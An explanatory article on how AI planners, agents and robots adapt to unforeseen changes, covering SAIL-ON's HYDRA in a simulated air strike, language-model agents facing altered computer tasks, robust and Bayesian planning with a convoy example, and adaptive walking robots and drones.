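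Chao and colleagues moved HYDRA to a simulated air strike. A surveillance drone reports the enemy's positions, and then F-35s try to destroy a radar station without being hit by a surface-to-air missile. Each campaign has twenty battles, and a randomly chosen novelty, such as an increase in the missile's range, appears in a randomly chosen battle.

HYDRA first plans a route using its existing model, which predicts that the strike will destroy the radar station and every aircraft will survive. When it flies the mission, the enemy uses the longer-range missile to shoot down aircraft on a route that should have been safe.

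After the battle, HYDRA measures how far the prediction was from the result. In its general form, the inconsistency score adds up the differences for every agent at every step:

inconsistency = sum of (γ^step × distance between the predicted state and the observed state)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less because small errors accumulate as a plan goes on. For the air strike, Chao and colleagues compared only the final states and weighted some differences more heavily than others. A lost aircraft added 10 points to the score. In the simpler of their two simulators, the longer-range missile produced a score of 20, which matches the loss of two aircraft.

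If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA looks for a change to its model that would have let it predict the outcome. It has a list of small permitted changes, such as making the missile's range one grid square longer or shorter, or making a target tougher. It runs the old plan through the model with each change and checks whether the predicted result is closer to the real one. If several changes fit equally well, it keeps the smallest. Adding one square to the missile's range reduced the score from 20 to 1. The search took 74 seconds on a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory.

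With the corrected range, HYDRA needed only ordinary replanning for the next battle. In one run that Chao and colleagues mapped, the aircraft took a new route, fired at the radar station from outside the missile's reach and returned to base.

### Why 5% can be a good score

The second simulator was noisier and more realistic. Chao and colleagues tested four novelties in it, and the baseline never destroyed the target after any of them. HYDRA's results varied a lot.

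| Novelty | HYDRA's target hits before | HYDRA's target hits after | Aircraft surviving after: baseline | Aircraft surviving after: HYDRA | HYDRA's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site beside the target | 100% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Longer-range missile | 78% | 9% | 0% | 64% | 22% |
| Hardened target | 83% | 64% | 100% | 93% | 17% |
| Severe weather | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

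In that test, a site that the aircraft must not hit stands so close to the target that any strike will destroy both. HYDRA cannot see this during the battle and learns it from a news report afterwards. The only acceptable response is to abort, which the designers had set HYDRA up to prefer. After the change, the baseline destroyed the protected site in 100% of battles and HYDRA in 5%. HYDRA's result is a success, because 5% is one battle in a twenty-battle campaign, which fits an agent that struck once, received the report and called off the later attacks.

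SAIL-ON's formula gives this a reaction score of 5/100 = 0.05, which looks terrible. The formula only works if "performance" includes everything the commander cares about, and target hits are only part of that.

HYDRA destroyed the radar station only 9% of the time, although it was still a proper target. Repair did save aircraft, since 64% survived and the baseline lost all of them. Chao and colleagues had weighted the inconsistency score to favour keeping aircraft alive, which partly explains this result. But in the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target every time after the same kind of change, with half the aircraft surviving. It lost most of that ability in the more realistic simulator, and a real air defence system would be messier still.

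HYDRA's false alarms are also a worry, because an agent that repairs its model after every unlucky battle may spoil a model that was fine. In the missile test, HYDRA hit the target in 78% of battles before anything had changed and raised false alarms in 22%. In the hardened-target test, the figures were 83% and 17%. Each pair adds up to 100%, which suggests that the misses and the false alarms happened in the same battles. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA's model did not yet account for all the ordinary randomness in this simulator. A commander at Desert One would have had the same difficulty telling bad luck from a wrong model.

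Chao and colleagues describe the baseline in one passage as the planner that came with the simulator, and in another as HYDRA with detection and repair switched off. The difference in results would come from repair alone only if the second description is right; otherwise, some of it could come from using a different planner. Either way, the baseline was easy to beat after the changes, when its rate of hitting the target fell from 100% of battles to 0%. SAIL-ON's improvement score would therefore be a perfect 1 for all four novelties, including the one where HYDRA managed only 9%.

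### Whose surprise was it?

People chose the five parts of the model that HYDRA could repair: where bad weather lies, where no-fly zones lie, whether a protected site stands near a target, how far each enemy missile reaches, and how much damage an enemy site can take. Four of these correspond directly to the four novelties in the realistic simulator. HYDRA wasn't told which change was coming or when, but people had already given it the right variable to adjust.

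The firewall between the program's designers and the novelties also seems to have been weaker here than in the games. Chao and three of his co-authors had helped write the earlier paper that sorted military novelties into the eight types, which they also cite for the realistic simulator. So the longer-range missile broke the program's assumption about range, but the designers had allowed for that figure to be wrong. The experiment tests whether a program can find the right correction among known possibilities, and it is weaker evidence about how a program would handle changes nobody foresaw.

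The simpler simulator included two novelties that matched no variable in HYDRA's model. In one, enemy aircraft patrolled a new area, and in the other, an advanced enemy jet appeared. HYDRA often attributed the resulting losses to a longer missile range and increased that range in its model. This explanation was wrong, but it kept HYDRA's aircraft out of the area and, by accident, away from the jets. HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle after these changes, and half of its aircraft survived.

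This fits the SAIL-ON finding that a system often doesn't need an accurate description of a change. It would need one when an inaccurate description that works in one situation fails in another. A false belief about a missile's range keeps aircraft out of one area, but it stops working if the jets patrol somewhere else. The convoy could have the same trouble. If its model had no figure for the bridge's strength, the nearest available repair might be to mark the bridge as destroyed. The trucks would correctly take the long road, but so would an ambulance that could have crossed safely.

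More variables would help with this but would make the search harder. With ten variables and four possible changes to each, there are 40 single changes, 720 combinations of two and 7,680 combinations of three. Bad weather already made the search hard in the air strike, because the storm could have been in any square along the route. HYDRA had to guess a square, store the guess, fly again and correct it, which took three repairs in one campaign.

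Repair also came only after each battle, because HYDRA's model predicts a sequence of steps, while in the simulators several aircraft act at once in continuous time. The predicted and actual situations therefore don't line up in the middle of a mission. Comparing the final states avoids this problem, but it means that HYDRA fights the first battle after a change with the old model. When the change was a longer-range missile, it lost the aircraft. An air force that flies many similar missions might learn this way, though with losses. A single attempt like the 1980 hostage rescue leaves no later mission in which to use the repaired model.

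Chao and colleagues name repair during the mission and more expressive changes to the model as their next priorities. For now, the gap between battles gives an intelligence officer time to read a repair such as "enemy missile range plus one square", compare it with other reports and, if necessary, reject it before the next aircraft take off. Mohan and colleagues see this readability as a considerable advantage over retraining a network, whose changes nobody can read.

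### Changing the rules as well as the numbers

In the air strike, HYDRA could adjust numbers and flip true-or-false statements, but some changes need a new rule. If Monopoly players now have to roll three dice, or capturing a chess piece now requires giving up one of your own, the model may have no existing number to adjust.

Coltrane, built at the research company Charles River Analytics, can in principle handle more of these cases. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) set out to recognise important changes immediately and characterise them from few observations. According to Holder and colleagues, the program writes small alterations to its own model as code, uses probability to choose among them, and looks for the smallest one that explains its observations. Because the alterations are code, they can change rules as well as numbers. Coltrane then searches through possible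 future moves under the new rules and works out new rules of thumb for judging positions, because the old ones may no longer work. Loyall's team tested it on altered versions of Monopoly and Doom. Holder's co-authors include Loyall, so their summary isn't an independent assessment.

Another SAIL-ON agent, by Goel and colleagues, combines a symbolic planner with computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Holder and colleagues call this a more robust approach. The planner handles the parts of the task that it can describe, and the learning methods handle the lower-level details. When events don't match the planner's predictions, the agent looks for what has changed and tries to adapt. Goel's team tested it extensively in a world similar to Minecraft. Combining the methods makes sense because a planner can't find a missing action by searching the actions it already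 has. For example, a convoy planner that includes only driving actions can't produce a plan to reinforce the bridge.

Later researchers have worked on this gap. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) covers discovering new actions for a planner and learning policies to carry them out. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) is about using language models to do the repair. A language model is trained on text about weak bridges and foul weather, so it might propose an explanation that no designer listed. It might also propose one that is plausible but false, so the system would still have to check each proposal against observations, as HYDRA does with its candidates.

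### People with slingshots

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) helps show how hard these changes are for people by comparing human players with eleven programs on altered versions of Angry Birds. It includes one novelty for each of the eight SAIL-ON types. For example, gravity pulls upwards, a fan blows objects sideways, or round wooden blocks behave like magnets. Each novelty is applied to five kinds of task, such as rolling an object into a target or making one fall on it, which gives forty combinations.

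Gamage and colleagues designed each altered task so that every solution involved the altered physics and the solution to the normal version would not work. They measured how often players succeeded after they had time to adapt, and how often they succeeded over the whole period, which gives higher scores to players that adapt quickly.

People did far better than the programs. Some programs that were good at the normal tasks became much worse after a change, and those that did adapt typically took longer than people. The experimenters even helped seven of the programs by signaling when the change had occurred.

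The comparison was somewhat uneven because people have spent their lives among fans, magnets and slippery floors. They already know about magnetism when the game introduces a magnetic block. A human staff still has that advantage in war, at least when the surprise resembles something its members have experienced. The programs were also fairly narrow. Three followed hand-written rules, one acted at random and seven were learning agents built for the test. None was a large language model trained on a broad range of human writing.

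### Noticing is not diagnosing

Language models have since closed some of that gap in background knowledge, but they still perform considerably worse when an assumption fails. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them as agents that type commands into a computer. The researchers took tasks that an agent could already complete, identified an assumption its solution relied on, and changed the computer so that the assumption was false. For example, a folder where the agent would normally save its work might no longer accept files. The task stayed the same and remained possible, and nobody told the agent about the change.

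After the changes, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest set of tasks, and from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8% on two harder sets. A model's success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9% on the easiest tasks, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash started lower, at 89.4%, but fell only to 74.2%.

When Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, without saying how to respond to it, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what had changed. The models usually noticed that something had. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more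 often repeated what had just failed, much as the replanner keeps sending trucks to the bridge.

This seems to contradict the SAIL-ON finding that characterising a change helps little. Part of the explanation may be that SAIL-ON's agents had to describe novelties in a language agreed with the evaluators, which differs from finding the cause of a particular failure. The tasks also differ. HYDRA's aircraft could survive with the wrong explanation because staying away from the area was a good response to several different threats. An agent that can't save a file can't complete its task by avoiding the folder, so it has to find out why the save failed or find another way to save the file. Diagnosis probably matters most when there is no safe, general response.

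The language-model experiment also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 designed the changes, judged each attempt and had to be able to solve every altered task at least once, which may have favoured it in the comparison. Each test contained one change to a piece of software, and no enemy was working against the agent. Singh and colleagues say their results don't establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once, to very long tasks or to open-ended use. However, these agents adapted in the middle of a task, which HYDRA could not do in the air strike.

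Training on more unchanged tasks did not close the gap. When Singh and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, the model completed 29.5% of altered tasks, with changes that were not in its training data. When the model also labeled the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, it completed 37.9% of altered tasks and 64.3% of unchanged ones.

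## Can a planner prepare in advance for conditions it cannot predict?

A planner can prepare for conditions it can't predict if someone has listed them as possible. HYDRA, the air-strike agent, lost aircraft to the longer-range missile before it corrected its model. If its designers had given it a possible missile range of four to six grid squares, it could have kept its aircraft seven squares from the missile, starting in the first battle. The aircraft would have survived, but they would have flown further than necessary whenever the range was really four.

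A planner can prepare for conditions it cannot predict in two main ways. In robust planning, it chooses actions that work acceptably under every condition in a stated set. Alternatively, it can give each possible world a probability, plan for the weighted average, and update the probabilities as reports come in.

### The worst case in a stated set

Both approaches start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. The convoy's choice of roads is a small example, with hours of travel as negative rewards.

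So far the convoy's planner has treated the 0.6 chance that the bridge is standing as a fact. A robust planner replaces each such number with a set of numbers it considers possible. The value of being in state s is then

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, r is the reward for the step, and γ discounts later rewards. The inner minimum gives each action's value under its least favourable probabilities, and the outer maximum selects the action whose worst case is best. Ordinary planning uses the same equation without the minimum.

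Suppose the staff know only that the chance p of a standing bridge lies somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Trying the bridge takes

2p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 5p hours on average

which is 5.5 hours at worst, when p is 0.3. The long road takes 5 hours, so the robust planner takes the long road.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) show how to solve this equation efficiently. Journal versions of both papers appeared in 2005. The planner works backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning, but for each state and action it also solves a small problem to find the worst probabilities in the set. For the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend, it does this by repeatedly halving an interval to find a single number.

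Nilim and El Ghaoui say that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's timings, the robust version of one standard method took almost twice as long as the ordinary version with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000. Iyengar warned that the code still needed optimising, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Two bad things at once

The efficient method depends on an assumption called rectangularity, under which the worst case for one state and action does not limit the worst case for any other. The planner can then solve many small problems separately, but it may also prepare for combinations of worst cases that can't happen together.

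A route might cross a river at a ford and then again by ferry further downstream. At high water, the ford takes 4 hours and the ferry takes 1. At low water, the ford takes 1 hour and the ferry takes 4 because it scrapes over sandbanks. The trip takes 5 hours in either case. A planner that treats the crossings as independent allows for high water at the ford and low water at the ferry, so it expects the trip to take up to 8 hours. It would choose a 6-hour road over this route and lose an hour every time.

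Dropping the assumption makes the mathematics much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even working out how badly one fixed policy could do may be NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all large cases. The proof rewrites a hard puzzle, whether a map allows a round trip that visits every point exactly once, as a question of this kind. A fast method for all such questions would also solve the puzzle quickly.

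Another drawback of the independence assumption is that it allows the probabilities to change every time the planner meets the same situation. Iyengar points out that in many applications the true probabilities are fixed but unknown, so the assumption does not fit. A planner that assumes the probabilities may change at every step cannot use what just happened to estimate them better.

Grand-Clément gives an example of what this can lose, restated here with roads. One of two roads is always blocked and the other is always open, but nobody knows which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random before each trip, so it gets through on an average of five trips out of ten. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then uses the result to take the open road on every later trip, for an average of nine and a half. If the planner treats the roads as independent, its worst case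 has both of them blocked, which makes sending anyone appear pointless.

### Where the set comes from

The range from 0.3 to 0.8 was invented. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui would build it from records. If the staff have reports on n similar bridges, and a fraction q of them were standing, Iyengar's method keeps every value of p for which

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ c/(2n)

The left side measures how far p is from the observed fraction. The constant c sets the confidence level, and it is 3.84 for 95% confidence with two possible outcomes.

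If 12 of 20 bridges were standing, the set runs from about 0.38 to 0.80. Trying the bridge then takes 5.1 hours at worst, so the convoy takes the long road. If 24 of 40 were standing, the fraction is the same, but the extra data narrows the set to between 0.45 and 0.75. The worst case falls to 4.8 hours, so the planner is rightly less cautious and the convoy tries the bridge.

The staff could get the same switch without any new data by asking for 90% confidence instead of 95%. The original 20 reports would then give a lower limit of about 0.42 and a worst case of 4.9 hours. The choice of road would depend on a setting that someone probably picked out of habit, long before the operation. A commander using such a planner should at least know what the setting is and whether a small change to it would change the route.

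The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that the simple approach of giving every probability its own upper and lower limit can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and produce very conservative policies. If a trip has ten possible mishaps, separate limits may allow all ten probabilities to be at their maximum together, even though the records make that combination very unlikely. A version of the formula above for many outcomes limits the total departure from the records, so if one mishap is much more common than expected, the others have to stay closer to their observed rates.

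Records also cover only the conditions in which they were collected. The planners of the Iran rescue had eighteen months of fleet data on their helicopters. They could have built a confidence region from that data to judge how far to trust the breakdown rate in ordinary flying. More months of the same data would have narrowed the region but provided no information about long flights through suspended dust.

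### Flying towards a storm

Robust planning can be less cautious than the practice it replaces. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, addresses how to route an airliner around storms. The best American storm forecasts of the time had a false alarm rate of 0.75 and a detection probability of 0.28. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted a false alarm rate of 0.20 and a detection probability of 0.80. Route planners nevertheless treated an area with a predicted storm as closed. On 19 May 2001, a large block of airspace went unused because of a forecast, and the weather there turned out to be fine.

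Nilim and colleagues keep these areas open in the model and attach a penalty to them. Each area either has a storm or doesn't, and the storm information updates every fifteen minutes. They count how often storms appeared, persisted and cleared in past weather, and use the counts to build a set of storm probabilities at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest average delay under the least favourable probabilities in the set. Because a pilot knows whether there is a storm within fifteen minutes' flight, the aircraft can head towards an area that might have a storm and turn away if it does.

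The aircraft can do this because it has time to turn, like the convoy that can drive back from the river. Planning for the worst storm probabilities is also much less pessimistic than assuming that every predicted storm will happen. But the model is simpler than real weather, since storms in the demonstration don't move, grow or shrink. Even then, each extra area doubles the number of combinations to consider.

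### The price of caution

Taking the long road saves the convoy half an hour in the worst case, 5 hours instead of 5.5. But if the true chance that the bridge is standing is 0.8, the bridge route averages 3 hours, and the long road takes two hours longer. The robust equation does not count this loss because it compares only worst cases. A staff that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would choose the bridge, using the same set of probabilities.

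Iyengar measured the trade-off on randomly generated problems in which a decision maker watches a changing situation and chooses when to stop and collect a reward. Each test compared an ordinary policy, which trusted the estimated probabilities, with robust policies at various confidence levels. At the 95% level, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimates were correct, but more than two and a half times as much under the worst probabilities that level allowed. The two policies seemed to differ in only a few critical states, so the robust one gave up little elsewhere.

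The trade-off may be less favorable in war than in these experiments, which Iyengar called "quite preliminary". A problem with 100 states came with a simulated history of a million steps. A staff in the first week of a war might have a few dozen relevant observations, so the set would be much larger and caution would reduce performance more. The problems were also randomly generated, so they provide little evidence of how often most of the risk in a real operation comes from a few decisions.

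Much of the later work tries to make robust plans less conservative by ruling out implausible combinations of bad luck. One kind of uncertainty set covered by Grand-Clément, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", limits how many parts of the model can be wrong at once. Suppose a route has five river crossings that normally take an hour each but could take four. A planner that treats them as independent allows 20 hours. If the staff assume that at most two crossings will take four hours, the worst case is 11 hours.

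Sets like this are less conservative because they give up some independence, but they can bring back the computing problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the difficulty has been overstated for some of them. An earlier proof of hardness depends on a very large set of possible models and does not cover the paper's own sets. This removes one reason to think that fast methods are impossible, but it does not show that a fast method performs well in the field. The staff would also have to justify the limit of two, since a single flood could easily spoil all five crossings.

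### Several worlds at once

The other approach would have the convoy's staff say how likely they think each possible world is. Suppose they consider two. In the bad one, a bridge like this has a 0.3 chance of standing, and in the good one it has a 0.8 chance. They give the bad world a probability of 0.4 and the good world 0.6. The overall chance of a standing bridge is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6

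so trying the bridge averages 4 hours, and the convoy starts towards it. The robust planner would have looked at the same two worlds and taken the long road.

Before the convoy reaches the turning for the bridge, a reliable report arrives that a similar bridge nearby is down. That has a probability of 0.7 in the bad world and 0.2 in the good one. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the probability of the report and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

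bad world: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which becomes 0.70

good world: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which becomes 0.30

The expected time over the bridge rises to 4.75 hours, which is still shorter than the long road. A report of another destroyed bridge then raises the belief in the bad world to about 0.89 and the expected time to about 5.2 hours, so the convoy switches to the long road.

The second report has to be independent of the first. If two drones have photographed the same wreck, the belief should stay at 0.70 and the convoy should keep going. A program that counted the wreck twice would turn the trucks away from a bridge that was still the better choice.

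This kind of planner can also work out how much information is worth. No single report would change the convoy's route, so waiting for one would waste time. Two reports would change the route only if both bridges were down, which has a probability of 0.22, and switching would then save about 14 minutes. Waiting for both reports is therefore worth about three minutes on average.

Nilim and El Ghaoui object that a Bayesian approach requires complete knowledge of the starting probabilities, which planners rarely have. This is a fair objection, but the starting probabilities don't always need to be exact. The convoy should switch when its belief in the bad world passes 0.8, so a staff that can't choose between 0.3 and 0.5 can still start for the bridge, since both are below 0.8. The starting probability does affect how quickly the convoy changes its mind. It would take three reports starting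 from 0.2, but only one from 0.6.

### Which part of the world has changed?

A real planner is usually unsure about both the current situation and the rules that govern it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) addresses both kinds of uncertainty together. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner can't see the whole state, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states. The paper's version adds a causal model, which describes separately how each part of the world responds to its causes.

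They represent a distribution shift as a change to one or more of these parts. Their example is a delivery rover prepared for city streets in mild weather and then sent somewhere with different friction or visibility. An ordinary POMDP planner can't identify which part of its model has stopped being accurate. For the convoy, a causal model might show that rain raises the river, which damages bridges, and that rain separately softens the roads. If someone opened a dam upstream, the planner could update its beliefs about the river and bridges without changing its beliefs about the roads.

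The planner holds a joint belief, meaning a probability for every combination of a current state and a possible shift. After each action and observation it updates the belief as follows:

new belief in (s′, shift) ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ over s of [ belief in (s, shift) × P(s′ | s, action, shift) ]

This is the convoy's calculation with the current state added. The planner needs joint beliefs about the current state and the underlying conditions because one observation can be evidence about both. A truck that is late at the river may be stuck now, or the roads may have become slower in general.

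Ceriscioli and Mohan's main result implies that existing POMDP methods can compute a plan from such beliefs. In the convoy problem, if b is the belief in the bad world, trying the bridge takes 3 + 2.5b hours and the long road takes 5. On a graph these are two straight lines that cross at b = 0.8, and the planner uses whichever is lower. Existing POMDP planners rely on the best value always being made of straight pieces like these. They prove that it keeps this form when the planner is also unsure which shift has happened, for any fixed number of steps ahead, although the number of pieces can grow very quickly in a large problem. The paper contains proofs and no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the approach would be fast enough for a vehicle or a headquarters.

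It may also be impossible to tell from observations which shift has occurred. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a fair coin that someone has altered so that it lands heads three-quarters of the time. The alteration might turn half of the tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails. Both give the same results with a fair coin, but they would have different effects on a coin that was already biased. A planner that assumed the wrong alteration could do well for a while and then fail in a new place, as HYDRA might have done with its false belief about the missile.

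### The road nobody doubted

Both planners account for uncertainty about the bridge but still assume that the long road takes exactly 5 hours. The robust planner sends every truck by the long road because its model doesn't include the possibility of delay or closure there. This cautious choice fails if a landslide has closed the road.

New evidence doesn't necessarily help, because Bayes' rule multiplies existing beliefs, and a world that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose engineers are blowing up nearly every bridge in the region, so the true chance of finding one standing is 0.05. As reports came in, the convoy's planner would become almost certain of its bad world, where the chance is 0.3, because that is the closest world on its list. Even in that world, ten destroyed bridges in a row would happen less than 3% of the time. A person would take that as a sign that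 the list was missing something, but the update only compares the worlds on it. Ceriscioli and Mohan's theorem has the same limit, since it covers an unknown shift from a stated set.

Designers can make the list longer, but each addition can change which action looks safe. Suppose the staff add a landslide that would hold the trucks on the long road for six hours, with a probability of up to 0.5. At worst, the long road then averages 8 hours and trying the bridge averages 7.6, because the convoy needs the long road only if the bridge is down. The robust planner now chooses the bridge it had been avoiding, although nothing about the bridge has changed.

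## How well do robots cope with physical conditions they were not trained on?

Robots cope well with physical conditions that vary by degree, such as friction, load and wind, if their training covered a similar range. They often cope with conditions somewhat outside that range too. They have done much worse when someone moves a camera, puts an object in a new place or asks for a different task, although the best models of 2026 handle some of the changes that the best models of 2025 could not.

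So far the convoy's planner has only had to choose a road. If a program also drives the trucks, it has to adjust to mud, heavy loads and worn brakes many times a second, which leaves no time to search for a new plan. Such a program is usually a policy, and many of these policies are trained with reinforcement learning. A robot that learns to walk this way falls over constantly at first, so its designers train it in a simulator.

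### The simulator gap

The simulator gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in the world. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives three causes. First, the real robot differs from its simulated copy, for instance because a motor is weaker than specified. Second, real ground differs from simulated ground. Third, the simulator's physics is approximate, especially for foot contact and ground that gives way, which are much harder to calculate than the motion of a rigid body through free space.

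Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real robot and adjusting the simulator to match. Kumar and colleagues point out that this takes new data for every new setup. The calibrated simulator also matches only the robot they measured, and it becomes less accurate as that robot's motors wear.

### Many slightly wrong simulators

Domain randomization removes the need to find the one correct simulator. Designers randomly vary the simulator's physical properties or appearance and train a single policy on all the versions. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reasoned that, with enough variety in training, the real world may look like just another variation. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It then located real objects to within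 about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

In practice, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, then vary it enough to cover the conditions the robot will meet. Someone therefore still has to choose which properties to vary and how far, much as the staff had to choose a range for the bridge.

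Unlike the robust planner, a policy trained this way is optimized for average performance across the simulated conditions. Suppose a walking robot can take long or short strides. Long strides get it across dry ground every time, but across ice only 20% of the time. Short strides get it across either surface in time on 70% of attempts. If half of the simulated ground is ice, long strides succeed 60% of the time on average, so a policy that can't tell the surfaces apart learns to take short ones. It will then fail on 30% of dry crossings, all of which it could have made with long strides. If only 5% of the ground is ice, long strides succeed 96% of the time on average, so the policy learns long strides and usually falls on ice, even though its training included ice.

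A robot that could tell the two surfaces apart would succeed 85% of the time when half the ground is ice. Some randomized policies have a memory of recent steps, which lets them make such distinctions to a limited extent. Online adaptation is designed mainly to make them.

### Half a second of walking

Kumar and colleagues tested their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, on the A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The method combines a base policy that moves the legs with an adaptation module that estimates the current conditions.

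The base policy was trained first. The simulator supplied 17 numbers describing the conditions, including the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A network compressed these into 8 numbers, which the policy used, along with the robot's posture and previous action, to choose a target position for each joint. Training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer.

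A real robot cannot look up those 17 numbers, but it can compare what it told its legs to do with what they did. If a foot moves further than the command should have moved it, for example, the ground may be slippery. The adaptation module estimates the 8 compressed numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. It learned to do this in the simulator, where the correct answer was available. Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk using the module's poor early estimates, so the module learned from stumbles as well as good walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

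In simulated tests, the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with domain randomization alone and 76.2% for a policy given the true conditions. Adaptation therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the other two policies. The test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges (loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg, for example), but the conditions changed more often, every 100 steps on average instead of every 250.

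Another version, which tried to estimate the original 17 numbers, succeeded only 56.5% of the time. A heavy load and a weak motor may make a leg sag in the same way, and if the right response is also the same, the robot doesn't need to know which it has. Similarly, agents in SAIL-ON could adapt to a change without describing it accurately.

The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It succeeded in 90% of its runs over oily plastic with plastic wrapped around its feet, and in 70% of its attempts to walk down steps on a hiking trail. It also carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, it rarely fell but didn't move forward. Some of these figures are rough because the indoor tests had only five trials each. An 80% success rate at stepping down 15 cm, for example, means four successes.

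The robot's training had not included stairs, soft ground or plants. Presumably it managed because a mattress or a bush affects its legs much like something in the simulator, such as uneven ground or a weak motor. This is encouraging for unforeseen conditions, because it suggests that a robot can handle a new problem if the problem affects its legs in a familiar way. But the robot was blind, so it could respond to an obstacle only after its legs touched it. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes fell after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once, and they thought a reliable walking robot would need vision.

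### Twelve minutes of wind

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, divided the problem in a similar way for a drone. Their controller estimates the force that the wind adds as

wind force = a₁ × φ₁(motion) + a₂ × φ₂(motion) + …

Each φ is a function of the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands, and each a is a weight. The functions describe how air acts on a moving drone in any wind, and the weights describe the wind blowing now. A network learned the functions from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. During flight, the functions stay fixed and the controller updates only the weights, based on how far the drone has strayed from its path and how far the predicted force was from the measured force.

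Functions that encoded details specific to the six training winds would cause the controller to make errors in a different wind. To prevent this, a second network was trained to predict the wind from the functions' output, and the training rewarded functions that made this prediction difficult.

O'Connell and colleagues then flew the drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. They compared Neural-Fly with three other controllers. One corrects slowly for accumulated error. The other two, L1 and INDI, are adaptive controllers that estimate the extra force directly, without a learned model, so their estimates lag slightly behind the actual force. The table gives the drone's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

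| Wind | Slow correction | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

On average, Neural-Fly reduced the error by 66% compared with slow correction, 42% compared with L1 and 35% compared with INDI. The last three rows show results for winds beyond those in the training data. At 8.5 metres per second, Neural-Fly's error was still 35% lower than INDI's, so its functions remained useful well outside their training range. At 12.1 metres per second, about twice the highest speed in training, its error was only 14% lower.

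The functions also worked when O'Connell and colleagues learned them from another drone, about half as heavy. The error in the strongest wind, 12.1 metres per second, rose only from 8.7 to 9.4 cm. Outdoors in a gentle breeze, the error was 7.5 cm, roughly double the indoor error in a similar wind, probably because GPS located the drone less precisely than the laboratory cameras did. The drone also flew through gates with about 10 cm to spare, but in winds that averaged only 3.1 metres per second. In the strongest wind, the average error alone would have used up most of that margin.

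This approach suits wind and load because a few numbers can describe them and the robot can sense their effect almost at once. A camera knocked sideways is harder to handle because the robot has to work out again where everything is.

### Moving the camera, and the soup

Much of the research since then has concerned robots that, unlike these two, have to recognise things. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and produces the movements of a robot arm. These models build on vision-language models trained on large numbers of images and texts, so one might expect them to keep working despite a new lamp or a different tablecloth.

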